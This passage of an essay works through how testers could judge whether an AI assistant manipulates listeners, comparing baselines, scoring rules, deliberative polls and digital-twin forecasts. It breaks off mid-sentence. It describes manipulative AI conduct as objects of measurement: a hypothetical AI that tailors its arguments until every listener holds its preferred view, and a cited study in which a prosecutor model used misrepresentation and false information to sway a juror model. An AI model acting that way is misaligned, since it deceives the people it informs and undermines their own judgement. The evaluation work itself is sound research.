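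Byrnes considers a version of the ideal-deliberation baseline. In this version, an AI manipulates a person if it pushes them away from what they would conclude with infinite time and good conditions for reflection, and counsels them if it pushes them towards that conclusion. Byrnes finds this worth considering, but wonders whether the result is well defined, whether someone with infinite time would go crazy, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. Tarsney's conditions remove the worry about infinite time, but not the other two. Byrnes works on AI that resembles the brain, and sets the idea aside mainly because of not knowing how to train such a system to have so abstract a motive. That problem doesn't arise for someone who only wants to measure how an existing AI affects its listeners.

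Several commenters on the post thought Byrnes was too pessimistic. One described deception without mentioning free will, as a case where one party's falsehoods or partial truths predictably give another party incorrect beliefs, and the second party acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first. This description works for false beliefs but is little help with changes in what people value.

Max Harms, who had proposed comparing a person's values with those they would have if the AI did nothing, distinguished giving someone information that changes their plans from changing their values. In his view, an AI may tell you that the store is closed, but it should not change how much you care about pigs by telling you intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that part of the post's criticism might be an overstatement. The distinction is useful to a tester because reflection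 is much more likely to settle when the store opens than how much pigs matter. It is hard to apply cleanly, though, since a story about pigs may also contain facts the listener didn't know.

Another commenter proposed consent as the dividing line, so that influence people have agreed to counts as guidance or therapy. Somebody replied that quite a few people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. When people consent, they are predicting how they will judge the change afterwards, and they can be wrong. But their later judgement is no safer a test because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person would be very happy to have been brainwashed. If the tester lets the listener reflect only after the message has influenced them, the listener may approve of the message because of that influence.

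Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* is about which changes of mind a person should trust. It starts from a formal notion of endorsement. You endorse your later self's opinion about a claim X if learning that opinion would lead you to adopt it:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(X \mid P_{\text{later}}(X) = p\big) = p$$

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that rational people always defer to their future opinions in this way. Demski finds this unrealistic for humans, because you shouldn't defer to yourself a year from now about what you had for lunch yesterday, or to yourself when drunk or exhausted. Demski calls the changes that deserve deference legitimate. In a reply to Byrnes, Demski gives the example of heroin. Many people refuse it even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that change legitimate.

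Demski lists dozens of possible marks of legitimate reasoning, such as that it survives attempts to disprove it and that nobody aimed it at a conclusion in advance, and expects no simple theory to capture them all. A tester can still use the list to supplement Tarsney's two conditions, which would allow someone to reflect while exhausted or with a salesman in the room. A sensible test would rule out both. But people also disagree about what makes reasoning legitimate. According to a comment on Demski's post, this can lead them to different conclusions, and they would find some of each other's disagreeable.

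### When reflection can end in different places

Even rested, unhurried reflection may reach different conclusions depending on where it starts. Suppose a patient first reads about pain relief, which prompts them to look up how soon people go hiking again after the operation, and they settle at a credence of 0.75 that the operation is worth having. If the same patient had first read about the recovery, they would have wondered who would look after the children, talked it over with a sister, and settled at 0.45. Extra time doesn't necessarily bring the two credences together, because the first argument influences which questions the patient asks next. The 0.60 in the earlier examples is then only the middle of a range from 0.45 to 0.75.

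The assistant's message takes the patient from 0.40 to 0.85. It passes a direction test only if the target is above 0.625, the midpoint of those two figures, because it leaves the patient further from any target below that. If the possible conclusions are spread evenly across the range, the message fails against 58% of them.

Flagging a message only when it fails against every conclusion in the range is far too lenient. Even a message that made the patient completely certain would bring them closer to 0.75 than silence does, so this rule would never flag an upward push. Flagging any message that fails against at least one conclusion is too strict. That rule would flag a message that took the patient to 0.60, the middle of the range, because silence leaves the patient closer to 0.45.

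Measuring the distance to the nearest conclusion in the range works better. Silence leaves the patient 0.05 below the bottom of the range and the assistant's message leaves them 0.10 above the top, so the message fails. A message that took the patient to 0.60 would pass, and one that made them certain would fail by a wide margin. If a message moves a patient between two beliefs inside the range, such as from 0.50 to 0.70, both distances are zero. The tester should report such a case as undecided instead of clearing it, since the patient could have endorsed either belief.

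A speaker can exploit these undecided cases when it talks to many people. Suppose patients consent to the operation at a credence of 0.55 or more. Two-thirds of the range lies above that, so about two-thirds of similar patients would consent after reflecting on their own. If 95% consent after talking to the assistant, each of them may hold a belief they could have reached unaided, even though the assistant has been choosing how they reach it. The tester can detect this only by comparing the spread of results across many patients with the spread that reflection alone produces.

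A comment on Byrnes's post suggests a similar sign of manipulation, which is that every listener ends up with the same view. An AI with the goal of making everyone prefer pink ponies will adjust its arguments until each listener does, whereas the results of honest counsel depend on the listener. Uniform results aren't proof of manipulation, because a good geography teacher also brings everyone to the same view of where Estonia is. They are more suspicious on questions where people would still disagree after reflection.

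The tester also has to decide which starting points for reflection count. Another commenter describes a proposal by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, under which an AI acts only if the person's future selves would approve on the whole, including those who would exist if the AI had done something else. Suppose an irresistible advert would make people want a world full of paperclips. The future self who saw the advert would be pleased with it, but almost all the others would be horrified to learn where it led, so the AI wouldn't show it. Similarly, most of the reflection that sets the tester's target should start from versions of the person who haven't seen the message being tested.

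But the future selves have to be weighted. In the commenter's example, a single experience would make someone care about cats one unit more, and no experience would make them care less. If futures with and without the experience count equally, the target moves by half a unit. Other weights give other targets, and there is no neutral way to choose the weights.

In practice, a tester could recruit several groups of similar patients, give each group the same file in a different order, leave them a week to think, and record their conclusions. The tester should choose the orders before seeing the assistant's message, because otherwise they could easily pick orders that make the assistant look good or bad.

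### Deliberative polls as a stand-in

Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model by putting people in semi-ideal conditions would take thousands of hours of human work at a minimum. Evaluators could instead forecast what people would conclude, or reuse deliberation that somebody has already organised.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of them. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some policies and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, the organisers ask for their views again. These final views are an estimate of what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the policies properly.

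*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four of these polls as a standard for judging AI models. The polls took place in the United States between 2019 and 2023, each with between 393 and 962 participants. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about which way opinion on a wealth tax should move can still agree on a fair process for changing that opinion.

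They recruited 4,088 Americans to give their opinions on proposals from the same polls, before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The 65 proposals covered topics such as taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. About three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

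The researchers compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll to see whether the models moved opinion as deliberation had. The table reports the strength of the evidence as p-values. A p-value of 0.02 means that, if there were no real association, chance would produce one at least as strong as the one observed about 2% of the time.

| | Political proposals | Proposals about chatbots |
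|---|---|---|
| Average size of a participant's change, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Association with the poll shifts, after discussing the topic | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| Association with the poll shifts, after talking about travel | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |
| Change in the spread of opinion (standard deviation) after discussing the topic | +0.11 | +0.10 |

Discussing a topic with a model therefore tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to the discussion, because they found no association among people who talked about travel. That is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large as the other, so an association would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects, although participants found some much more compelling and enjoyable than others. All six are now old, and the researchers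 describe their results as a snapshot.

The results for the spread of opinion are less reassuring. The spread fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose after the conversations with the models. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed with the models (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do. The wider spread may also have had little to do with the discussions, because the difference from the travel group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

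Matching averages can hide a lot of movement in the wrong direction. Suppose half of a group starts at 3 out of 10 on some proposal and the other half at 7. Deliberation would bring them to 4.5 and 6.5, but a chatbot leaves them at 3 and 8. The average is 5.5 in both cases, so the chatbot matches the poll's average. But it has left the second half 1.5 points from their deliberated view, and they would have been only 0.5 away if it had said nothing. A direction test applied to individuals would flag the second half's move from 7 to 8.

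The correlation across proposals can also be high when a model overshoots. If a model moved opinion three times as far as the poll did on every proposal, the correlation would be perfect, yet people would end up further from the deliberated view than if they had never talked to the model. To judge a particular message, a tester therefore needs to measure how far it leaves people from the deliberated view, as well as the correlation.

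Hewitt and colleagues warn against using DeliberationBench as a training target. A model could produce the same shifts as a poll by very different means, so matching the polls doesn't show that it persuades people the way deliberation does.

They also acknowledge several weaknesses in the standard itself. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely free of bias. The ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from Americans, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant information had changed since the most recent poll, and they expect many of the proposals they kept to need new polls soon.

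The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a different objection to relying on small groups of citizens who deliberate on everyone's behalf. She argues that asking the rest of the public to accept the conclusions of a discussion they did not take part in is asking for blind deference. The objection also applies to manipulation, because Tarsney is concerned with what this listener would endorse, while a poll records what other people concluded after talking to one another. A listener with different priorities could reflect for a month and still disagree with them.

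Finally, a model may do better than a poll. It might provide a relevant fact that the briefing materials left out, and so move people in the opposite direction from the poll for a good reason. Hewitt and colleagues think it would be wrong to penalise a model for this, and recommend investigating large differences one at a time. They would be especially concerned about differences that benefit the company that made the model.

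## Checking the four baselines on the same cases

A tester who is choosing a baseline can run the same messages through all four and see where the verdicts differ. The seven cases below do this with invented credences:

- A teacher explains that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons.
- A news channel reports only the crimes of one group, until a viewer thinks the group unusually criminal.
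- An assistant knows that recovery from an operation takes two months but never mentions it to a patient who expects a weekend.
- A neighbour describes drowned families to convince someone that their street will flood tonight, which the evidence makes likely.
- A seller falsely calls a small house big, and the buyer infers, correctly, that it has four bedrooms. (Abdulhai and colleagues suggest this example.)
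- An assistant tells a patient that a supplement probably works as well as surgery, which is false. Without an answer, the patient would have asked a salesman, who tells the same lie more convincingly.
- An assistant accurately reports that forecasters expect a dry day, and a hiker becomes almost certain of it.

The neutral message is a short, fair leaflet or bulletin. Full information is the credence that the public evidence supports, and ideal deliberation is the credence that the listener would endorse after a week with that evidence. The tester uses a change test for silence and the neutral message, which flags a message that leaves the listener's credence more than 0.20 from the baseline. For full information and ideal deliberation, the tester uses a direction test that starts from silence and measures distance by absolute difference.

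| Case | After the message | Silence | Neutral message | Full information | Ideal deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct lesson (seasons) | 0.95 | 0.30, flagged | 0.80, passes | 0.99, passes | 0.97, passes |
| Selected truths (crime) | 0.75 | 0.30, flagged | 0.20, flagged | 0.05, flagged | 0.10, flagged |
| Known error left in place (long recovery) | 0.10 | 0.10, passes | 0.90, flagged | 0.99, passes | 0.97, passes |
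| Frightening but accurate warning (flood) | 0.90 | 0.10, flagged | 0.45, flagged | 0.85, passes | 0.80, passes |
| Falsehood leading to a true belief (bedrooms) | 0.75 | 0.30, flagged | 0.90, passes | 1.00, passes | 1.00, passes |
| Lie displacing a worse liar (supplement) | 0.65 | 0.80, passes | 0.10, flagged | 0.05, passes | 0.05, passes |
| Accurate advice, overconfident listener (dry day) | 0.99 | 0.75, flagged | 0.86, passes | 0.90, passes | 0.85, flagged |

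### Where the verdicts split

The lesson fails only when the baseline is silence, because that test measures the size of the change but not its accuracy. It passes when the baseline is the neutral message, because a leaflet would have taught the student most of the same thing.

The flood warning fails against both. A dry bulletin would have left the listener at 0.45, and the neighbour's frightening description added the other 0.45. The warning passes against the two targets because it leaves the listener close to them, and a direction test doesn't measure how the speaker got the listener there. A tester who thinks that fear bypasses reason may want the warning flagged, but one who mainly wants people to leave the street will not.

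Experiments with language models also suggest that the size of a change is a poor guide to how the speaker produced it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, analysed 8,800 simulated trials based on records from London's Old Bailey court. One model prosecuted, and another played a juror who began with a credence of 0.10 that the defendant was guilty. After allowing for the strength of each case and the instructions to the prosecutor, they found that misrepresentation, false information and coercive language were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift, but that logical argument was associated with larger shifts too. A change test that flagged large shifts would therefore have flagged honest arguments as well as invented evidence.

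The assistant's silence about the recovery and its lie about the supplement fail only against the neutral message. The silence baseline misses both, and so do the direction tests, because they also start from silence. The patient who expects a weekend in bed is 0.89 from the evidence with or without the assistant. The patient who asks about the supplement ends up 0.60 from the evidence, but without the assistant, the salesman's lie would have left them 0.75 from it.

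If the direction test starts from the leaflet, both messages go from passing to failing, because the leaflet would have left these patients 0.09 and 0.05 from what the evidence supports. The lesson and the flood warning pass and the other five messages fail, whichever of the two targets the tester uses. Most people would probably judge the seven messages in much the same way, though some would excuse the assistant that reported the weather accurately. The calculation is the same as in a shortfall test with the leaflet as the only alternative message.

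The result depends on having a good leaflet. If the leaflet about the house didn't mention bedrooms and left the buyer at 0.40, the seller's lie would pass, because 0.75 is closer to the truth. If the tester takes "neutral" to mean the source the patient would otherwise have used, the salesman becomes the baseline and the lie about the supplement passes again.

In the table, the lie about the house gets the same four verdicts as the teacher's lesson. Moving the threshold might separate them, but only by luck, since each test measures only a credence that has moved towards the truth. As with the vaccine's rare side effect, the tester has to ask about a second claim. Suppose the buyer's credence that the house is big would have been 0.40 without the lie and is 0.90 with it, when the true answer is 0. Adding the distances for both claims gives 1.10 after silence and 1.15 after the lie, so the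 direction test now flags the lie. But if the tester counts the size of the house half as much as the number of bedrooms, the totals are 0.90 and 0.70, and the lie passes. That weighting could be reasonable, because the buyer may well care more about bedrooms.

Full information and ideal deliberation disagree only about the hiker. The evidence supports a credence of 0.90 in a dry day, but after a week of reflection this hiker would settle at 0.85, perhaps because they remember getting soaked after good forecasts. The message moves their credence from 0.75 to 0.99, which is an improvement if the target is above 0.87 and a deterioration if it is below. It is therefore an improvement under full information but a deterioration under ideal deliberation, which takes account of the hiker's own caution.

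### A prosecutor who never lies

A tester who judges a policy has to average its effects over many listeners or situations. A standard economics example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), shows how differently the tests can behave with such averaging.

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant and wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts at 0.5 or more. The law requires the prosecutor to report the investigation's findings fully and honestly, but the prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed it.

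The best design for the prosecutor always reports guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also reports guilt for three innocent defendants in every seven. The probability of a guilty report is then

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

and the judge's credence after such a report is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.6} = 0.5$$

This is just enough to convict. If the investigation reported guilt for more of the innocent, the judge would stop convicting on its reports, and if it reported guilt for fewer, the prosecutor would lose convictions. After a report of innocence, the judge's credence in guilt is 0, because the investigation never clears a guilty defendant. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

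| | No information | Prosecutor's design | Fully revealing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants convicted | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Average change in credence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute change | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Average distance from the truth | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts | 30% | 30% | 0% |

The average change is zero because the increases and decreases cancel. The judge's credence rises by 0.2 in 60% of cases and falls by 0.3 in the other 40%. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of possible later beliefs "Bayes plausible" if its average equals the earlier belief, and this holds for any investigation that a judge with an accurate view of its design could face:

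$$\sum_{r} \Pr(r)\,\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid r) = \Pr(\text{guilty})$$

Here r stands for each possible report. A Bayesian listener updates by the rules of probability, as this judge does. The signed changes in such a listener's belief always average to zero, however the speaker slants the evidence, so a test has to keep increases and decreases from cancelling out. The average absolute change does this, and it is 0.24 for the prosecutor's design and 0.42 for the fully revealing design. A change test with a threshold of 0.30 would therefore clear the prosecutor's design and flag complete disclosure.

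The prosecutor's design passes the direction test because it cuts the average distance from the truth from 0.42 to 0.30. More generally, Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that a Bayesian's expected credence in the true answer never falls after new information, whichever answer is true. Even among innocent defendants, the judge's average credence in guilt falls from 0.30 to about 0.21. So if listeners understand how a speaker selects what to say, a direction test on their average credence will never flag the speaker.

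A message can still mislead many people even if it moves beliefs toward the truth on average. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice's credence that a die is loaded is 0.10. A loaded die would show five on 20% of throws instead of one in six. Suppose the die is loaded and Alice sees one throw. Her credence rises to 0.118 if the throw shows five and drops to 0.096 if it shows any other number. Her average credence rises slightly, to 0.1006, although four throws in five move her away from the truth. The evidence from the throw passes under Tarsney's definition if "tends to" refers to the average effect, but fails if it refers to what happens to most people.

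The prosecutor fails the shortfall test. A fully revealing investigation was available and would have brought the average distance to zero, so the prosecutor's design falls short by 0.30. The judge's verdicts support this result. With no information, the judge acquits everybody and is wrong about the 30% who are guilty. With the prosecutor's design, the judge convicts all the guilty and an equal number of innocent people, and is again wrong 30% of the time. The design makes the judge's beliefs more accurate but does not reduce the number of wrong verdicts.

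### Judges who misunderstand the investigation

Most listeners know much less than this judge about how a speaker chose the evidence. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the investigation is fully revealing. A guilty report then raises the judge's credence to 1.00 instead of 0.50, and average credence rises from 0.30 to 0.60. A nonzero average change therefore shows that the listener is either updating incorrectly or mistaken about the speaker.

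This judge is completely right about 70% of defendants and completely wrong about the 30% who are innocent but convicted, so in the direction test the average distance from the truth is 0.30. Surprisingly, that is the same as for the judge who understood the investigation, and better than after silence. With squared differences, the average is 0.21 after silence, 0.15 for the judge who understands and 0.30 for the one who doesn't. The tester therefore needs the squared measure, or something like it, to detect the damage from misplaced certainty.

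Many real listeners fall between the two judges and have some experience of the speaker. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) models a judge who has to estimate the prosecutor's honesty from a sample of past cases. It finds that one sample size is best for the judge, meaning it leads the prosecutor to choose the most informative signal. Anyone testing a real assistant would have to record how much experience its users have with it, because the same policy could mislead new users and be harmless to experienced ones.

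A tester can check whether the judge's beliefs move too much without knowing which defendants are guilty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement by the square of each change in credence, and uncertainty by b(1 − b), where b is the credence. They show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For the judge who understands the investigation, uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.15 on average, and the average movement is also 0.06. For the judge who takes the report at face value, uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0, but the average movement is 0.33.

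Excess movement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the listener. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who overreact to news or neglect what they knew before will show the same pattern even when the speaker is honest. A listener who understands how the speaker slants the evidence won't show it, so the prosecutor in the original example would also pass this check.

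### When the measure of distance changes the verdict

The choice of distance measure also matters for a single message. The hiker moves from 0.75 to 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.90. As an earlier example with the same figures showed, such a message passes by absolute difference but fails by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table below adds two more measures:

| Measure of distance from 0.90 | At 0.75 | At 0.99 | Direction test |
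|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 0.15 | 0.09 | Passes |
| Squared difference | 0.0225 | 0.0081 | Passes |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, target relative to belief | 0.072 | 0.144 | Flagged |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, belief relative to target | 0.092 | 0.071 | Passes |

The divergence is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It depends on ratios between probabilities, while the other measures depend on differences. The evidence supports a probability of 0.10 for rain. At 0.75, the hiker gives rain a probability of 0.25, which is two and a half times the supported value. At 0.99, they give it 0.01, which is a tenth of the supported value.

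The divergence can be calculated in two ways, and the choice between them is enough to reverse the verdict. With target q and belief b, the last row of the table uses

$$b\ln\frac{b}{q} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-q}$$

This formula weights each outcome by the hiker's credence, so the tenfold error about rain hardly counts once the hiker has almost ruled rain out. The version that flags the message weights each outcome by its target probability, so an error about rain counts in proportion to how likely rain is. Tarsney doesn't specify which direction of the divergence to use, but a tester needs the version that weights by the target probability to detect overconfidence.

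*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that this kind of reversal is systematic. It compares the Brier score, which uses squared differences, with the logarithmic score, which ranks beliefs in the same order as the target-weighted divergence. When one forecast is too high and another too low, the two scores rank them in opposite orders over a range of errors. For the hiker, the range begins at about 0.977. A message that raises their belief above that fails by the divergence but passes by absolute or squared difference, even if it makes them completely certain.

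The disagreement matters most for small risks. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out that if an event has a true probability of 0.001, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002. Suppose the event is a rare drug reaction and a patient's credence that they will have it is 0.003. An assistant that convinces them it can't happen moves them closer to the truth by absolute or squared difference. The divergence becomes infinite, because the patient has ruled out something that does occur. The paper suggests that the Brier score may be suitable when overconfidence is less dangerous, which is a reasonable guide for testers too. The score may therefore suit the case of a hiker who risks getting wet on a short walk, but not that of a patient who may die after ignoring the early signs of a serious reaction.

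Requiring a proper scoring rule, which rewards the credence that the evidence supports, doesn't settle which rule to use, because the Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains that even strictly proper rules can rank two forecasts differently when neither is perfect, and listeners' beliefs almost never are.

Questions with three or more answers bring a further problem, because a true message that correctly rules out a false answer can increase the measured distance from the truth. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, give an example about the causes of autism. In 1999, a well-informed scientist might have had these credences:

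| Hypothesis | Before the vaccine studies | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental causes, but not the MMR vaccine (true) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| No environmental causes (false) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| The MMR vaccine is a cause (false) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score (higher is worse) | 0.555 | 0.562 |

The studies eliminated the false vaccine hypothesis and raised the scientist's credence in the true hypothesis, but the Brier score got worse because more than half of the credence lost by the vaccine hypothesis went to the other false one. A direction test using this measure would flag an accurate public-health message.

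Defenders of the Brier score can reply that it is worse to concentrate one's credence on a single false answer than to spread it among several. They can also point out that updating on the evidence still gives the best expected score, so the scientist was merely unlucky. Lewis and colleagues find it implausible to call eliminating a false theory bad luck, and argue that such cases are common in the history of science. The tester can avoid the problem by scoring only the listener's credence in the true answer, as a simple logarithmic score does, and the message about the vaccine then passes. Asking a yes-or-no question about each hypothesis and reporting the results separately shows where the problem lies but doesn't remove it. The message passes on the vaccine and on the true hypothesis, and fails only on the claim that autism has no environmental causes.

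### Checking a proposed baseline

The same approach works for any baseline that somebody proposes, and needs nothing more than a spreadsheet.

1. Write down the whole test: the starting point, the target if there is one, the measure of distance, the threshold, the time of measurement, and the claims on which the tester will question listeners.
2. Collect cases like the seven above, with some from the setting in which the system will work. Decide which messages the test should flag before calculating anything.
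3. Estimate the credences for each case and calculate the verdicts. Where a verdict is wrong, replace the starting point, the target and the measure one at a time to find out which of them is responsible.
4. Look for a message that should pass and one that should fail but that look alike to the test, as the lesson and the lie about the house do. A new threshold is unlikely to separate such pairs reliably, so add a claim on which they differ, or a separate rule against false statements.
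5. Change each estimate by a plausible error. The hiker's verdict under ideal deliberation reverses if the deliberated credence is 0.88 instead of 0.85, so nobody should rely on it without a precise estimate.
6. Test some simple policies as well as single messages. These should include a speaker who says nothing, one who makes every listener certain, one who discloses everything, and the prosecutor.

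Suppose a tester proposes the average opinion of the public as a target, because surveys can measure it cheaply. If the public average for the claim about the seasons is 0.35, the student would have been 0.05 from the target without the lesson, at 0.30, and is 0.60 from it after the lesson, at 0.95. The direction test therefore flags a correct lesson. For the flood, suppose the average on the street is 0.10, the same as the listener's credence before the neighbour spoke. Any warning that raises the listener's credence will then fail the test. The tester can reject the proposal on these grounds before recruiting any participants.

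## Which baselines a superhuman predictor could estimate

The credences in the seven cases were invented. A tester with a real message has to forecast them, perhaps with a predictor that understands people far better than any human. That predictor would still need data to learn from, and the tester would still need a way to check its forecasts. The baselines differ a great deal in both respects.

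### Data, checks and errors

| Baseline | Data for training the forecast | Best available check | Where errors grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Control groups in past experiments | Leave a random group without the message | Long silences, in which other influences build up |
| Fixed neutral message | Experiments with placebos and plain texts | Give a random group the neutral message | Texts unlike those in the data |
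| Usual source | Diaries, online records, trials in which people give up a service | Withdraw the assistant from a random group | Guesses about where people would go and what they would find there |
| Full information (the truth) | Past questions with known answers | Wait for the outcome | Questions that nobody ever settles |
| Full information (the listener's belief) | Opinions of well-informed people | Have people read as much as they can | Everything they had no time to read |
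| Ideal deliberation | Deliberative polls, people who have reflected for a week | Give a random group a week of research | Each further step of reflection |

Randomising is a good way to check the average belief patients would hold if they received no message. If patients' credences have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the tester sends a message to 1,000 of them and nothing to another 1,000, the difference between the two averages will usually be within about 0.02 of the true average effect. The same design works when the baseline is a neutral message instead of silence.

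The tester can estimate how large the predictor's errors typically are by having it forecast the silence belief of all 2,000 patients in advance, then comparing the forecasts for the silent group with what those patients actually believe. Because patients were assigned to the groups at random, the forecasts should be about as accurate for the patients who got the message. The tester can't check individual forecasts for those patients, because their silence beliefs never existed, and so can't tell which of the forecasts are wrong.

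A tester can't check forecasts of the two targets this way. The tester can pay patients to research an operation for a week and see what they conclude, but that only checks a forecast of a week's research. If the predictor forecasts that another month would change their minds, or that they would think differently after reading all the records, the tester has nothing to compare the forecast with.

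Errors in the target also do more damage. As the patient's case showed, an upward push fails the direction test when the target is below the midpoint of the silence belief and the belief after the message. An error of 0.10 in the silence belief moves this halfway point by only 0.05, while an error of 0.10 in the target counts in full. If the errors in the silence belief and the target are independent and have typical sizes σₛ and σₜ, the typical error in the gap between the target and the halfway point is

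$$\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma_s^2}$$

For that patient, the halfway point is 0.625 and the deliberated belief is 0.60, a gap of 0.025. If each forecast has a typical error of 0.10, the typical error in the gap is 0.11, and the test is correct only about 59% of the time.

### Predicting averages

Language models already forecast average effects well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters. But GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't measure.

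A harder test is to forecast effect sizes for studies whose results are not yet public. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models with no web access the plans that researchers had registered for their trials. She then compared the forecasts with results that came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Guessing the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

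The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a tester could use the ranges to decide which messages most need a real experiment.

If patients' credences have a standard deviation of 0.25, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is only 0.013 in credence. The forecasts a tester would need would probably be less accurate, because Vivalt chose trials with detailed plans and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. A conversation with an assistant is harder to describe in advance because it depends on what the listener says.

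Forecasting an effect is also easier than forecasting a belief. If a model overestimates everybody's trust in surgeons by 0.10, it makes the same error with and without the message, and the errors cancel when the tester subtracts one forecast from the other. The error remains if the tester needs to know whether the patient's deliberated belief is 0.60 or 0.70. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) accept that simulated participants can misjudge the size of an effect and still be useful for choosing which experiments to run. In their foreign-policy experiments, simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons.

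More training data on people should help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and trained models on them. In studies the models had never seen, the best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than the same model's predictions did without this training. Experiments like these have control groups and neutral conditions, so similar archives could be used to train models to forecast those baselines, but no comparable archive exists for what people believe after a month of reflection.

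### Predicting individuals

A tester who wants to know whether a message misled a particular patient needs a forecast for that patient. Several research groups have built "digital twins" to make this kind of forecast. A digital twin is a language model that is given a lot of information about one real person and is meant to answer new questions as that person would.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes some of the best-known results, from Park and colleagues, who built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Because people don't answer perfectly consistently, Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by how accurately the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. On this measure, the twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey and 0.66 on economic games. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the survey.

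The largest test gave a less encouraging result. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had already asked people more than 500 questions each. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a piece of misinformation, and put the same questions to their digital twins. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict which people answer higher than others.

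| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes a model given hundreds of facts about a person from one given none, because a guess near the middle of the scale is usually close to anyone's answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had low average errors but stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone. A developer who claims to know what each patient would have believed should therefore also report the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people.

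The twins in Peng and colleagues' study also gave inaccurate averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so asking ten real people would have given a slightly better estimate.

Kinzinger and Hartmann did better with twins of 500 participants in a long-running German survey, reaching correlations of up to 0.59 and accuracy of up to 78.8%. However, their test questions came from the same survey as the information in the twins, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies with new material. A test of manipulation is more like the Peng study, because the message is usually new. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that each further batch of information about a person helped less than the one before.

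Suppose again that patients' credences have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the forecasts are otherwise well adjusted, a correlation of r leaves a typical error for one patient of

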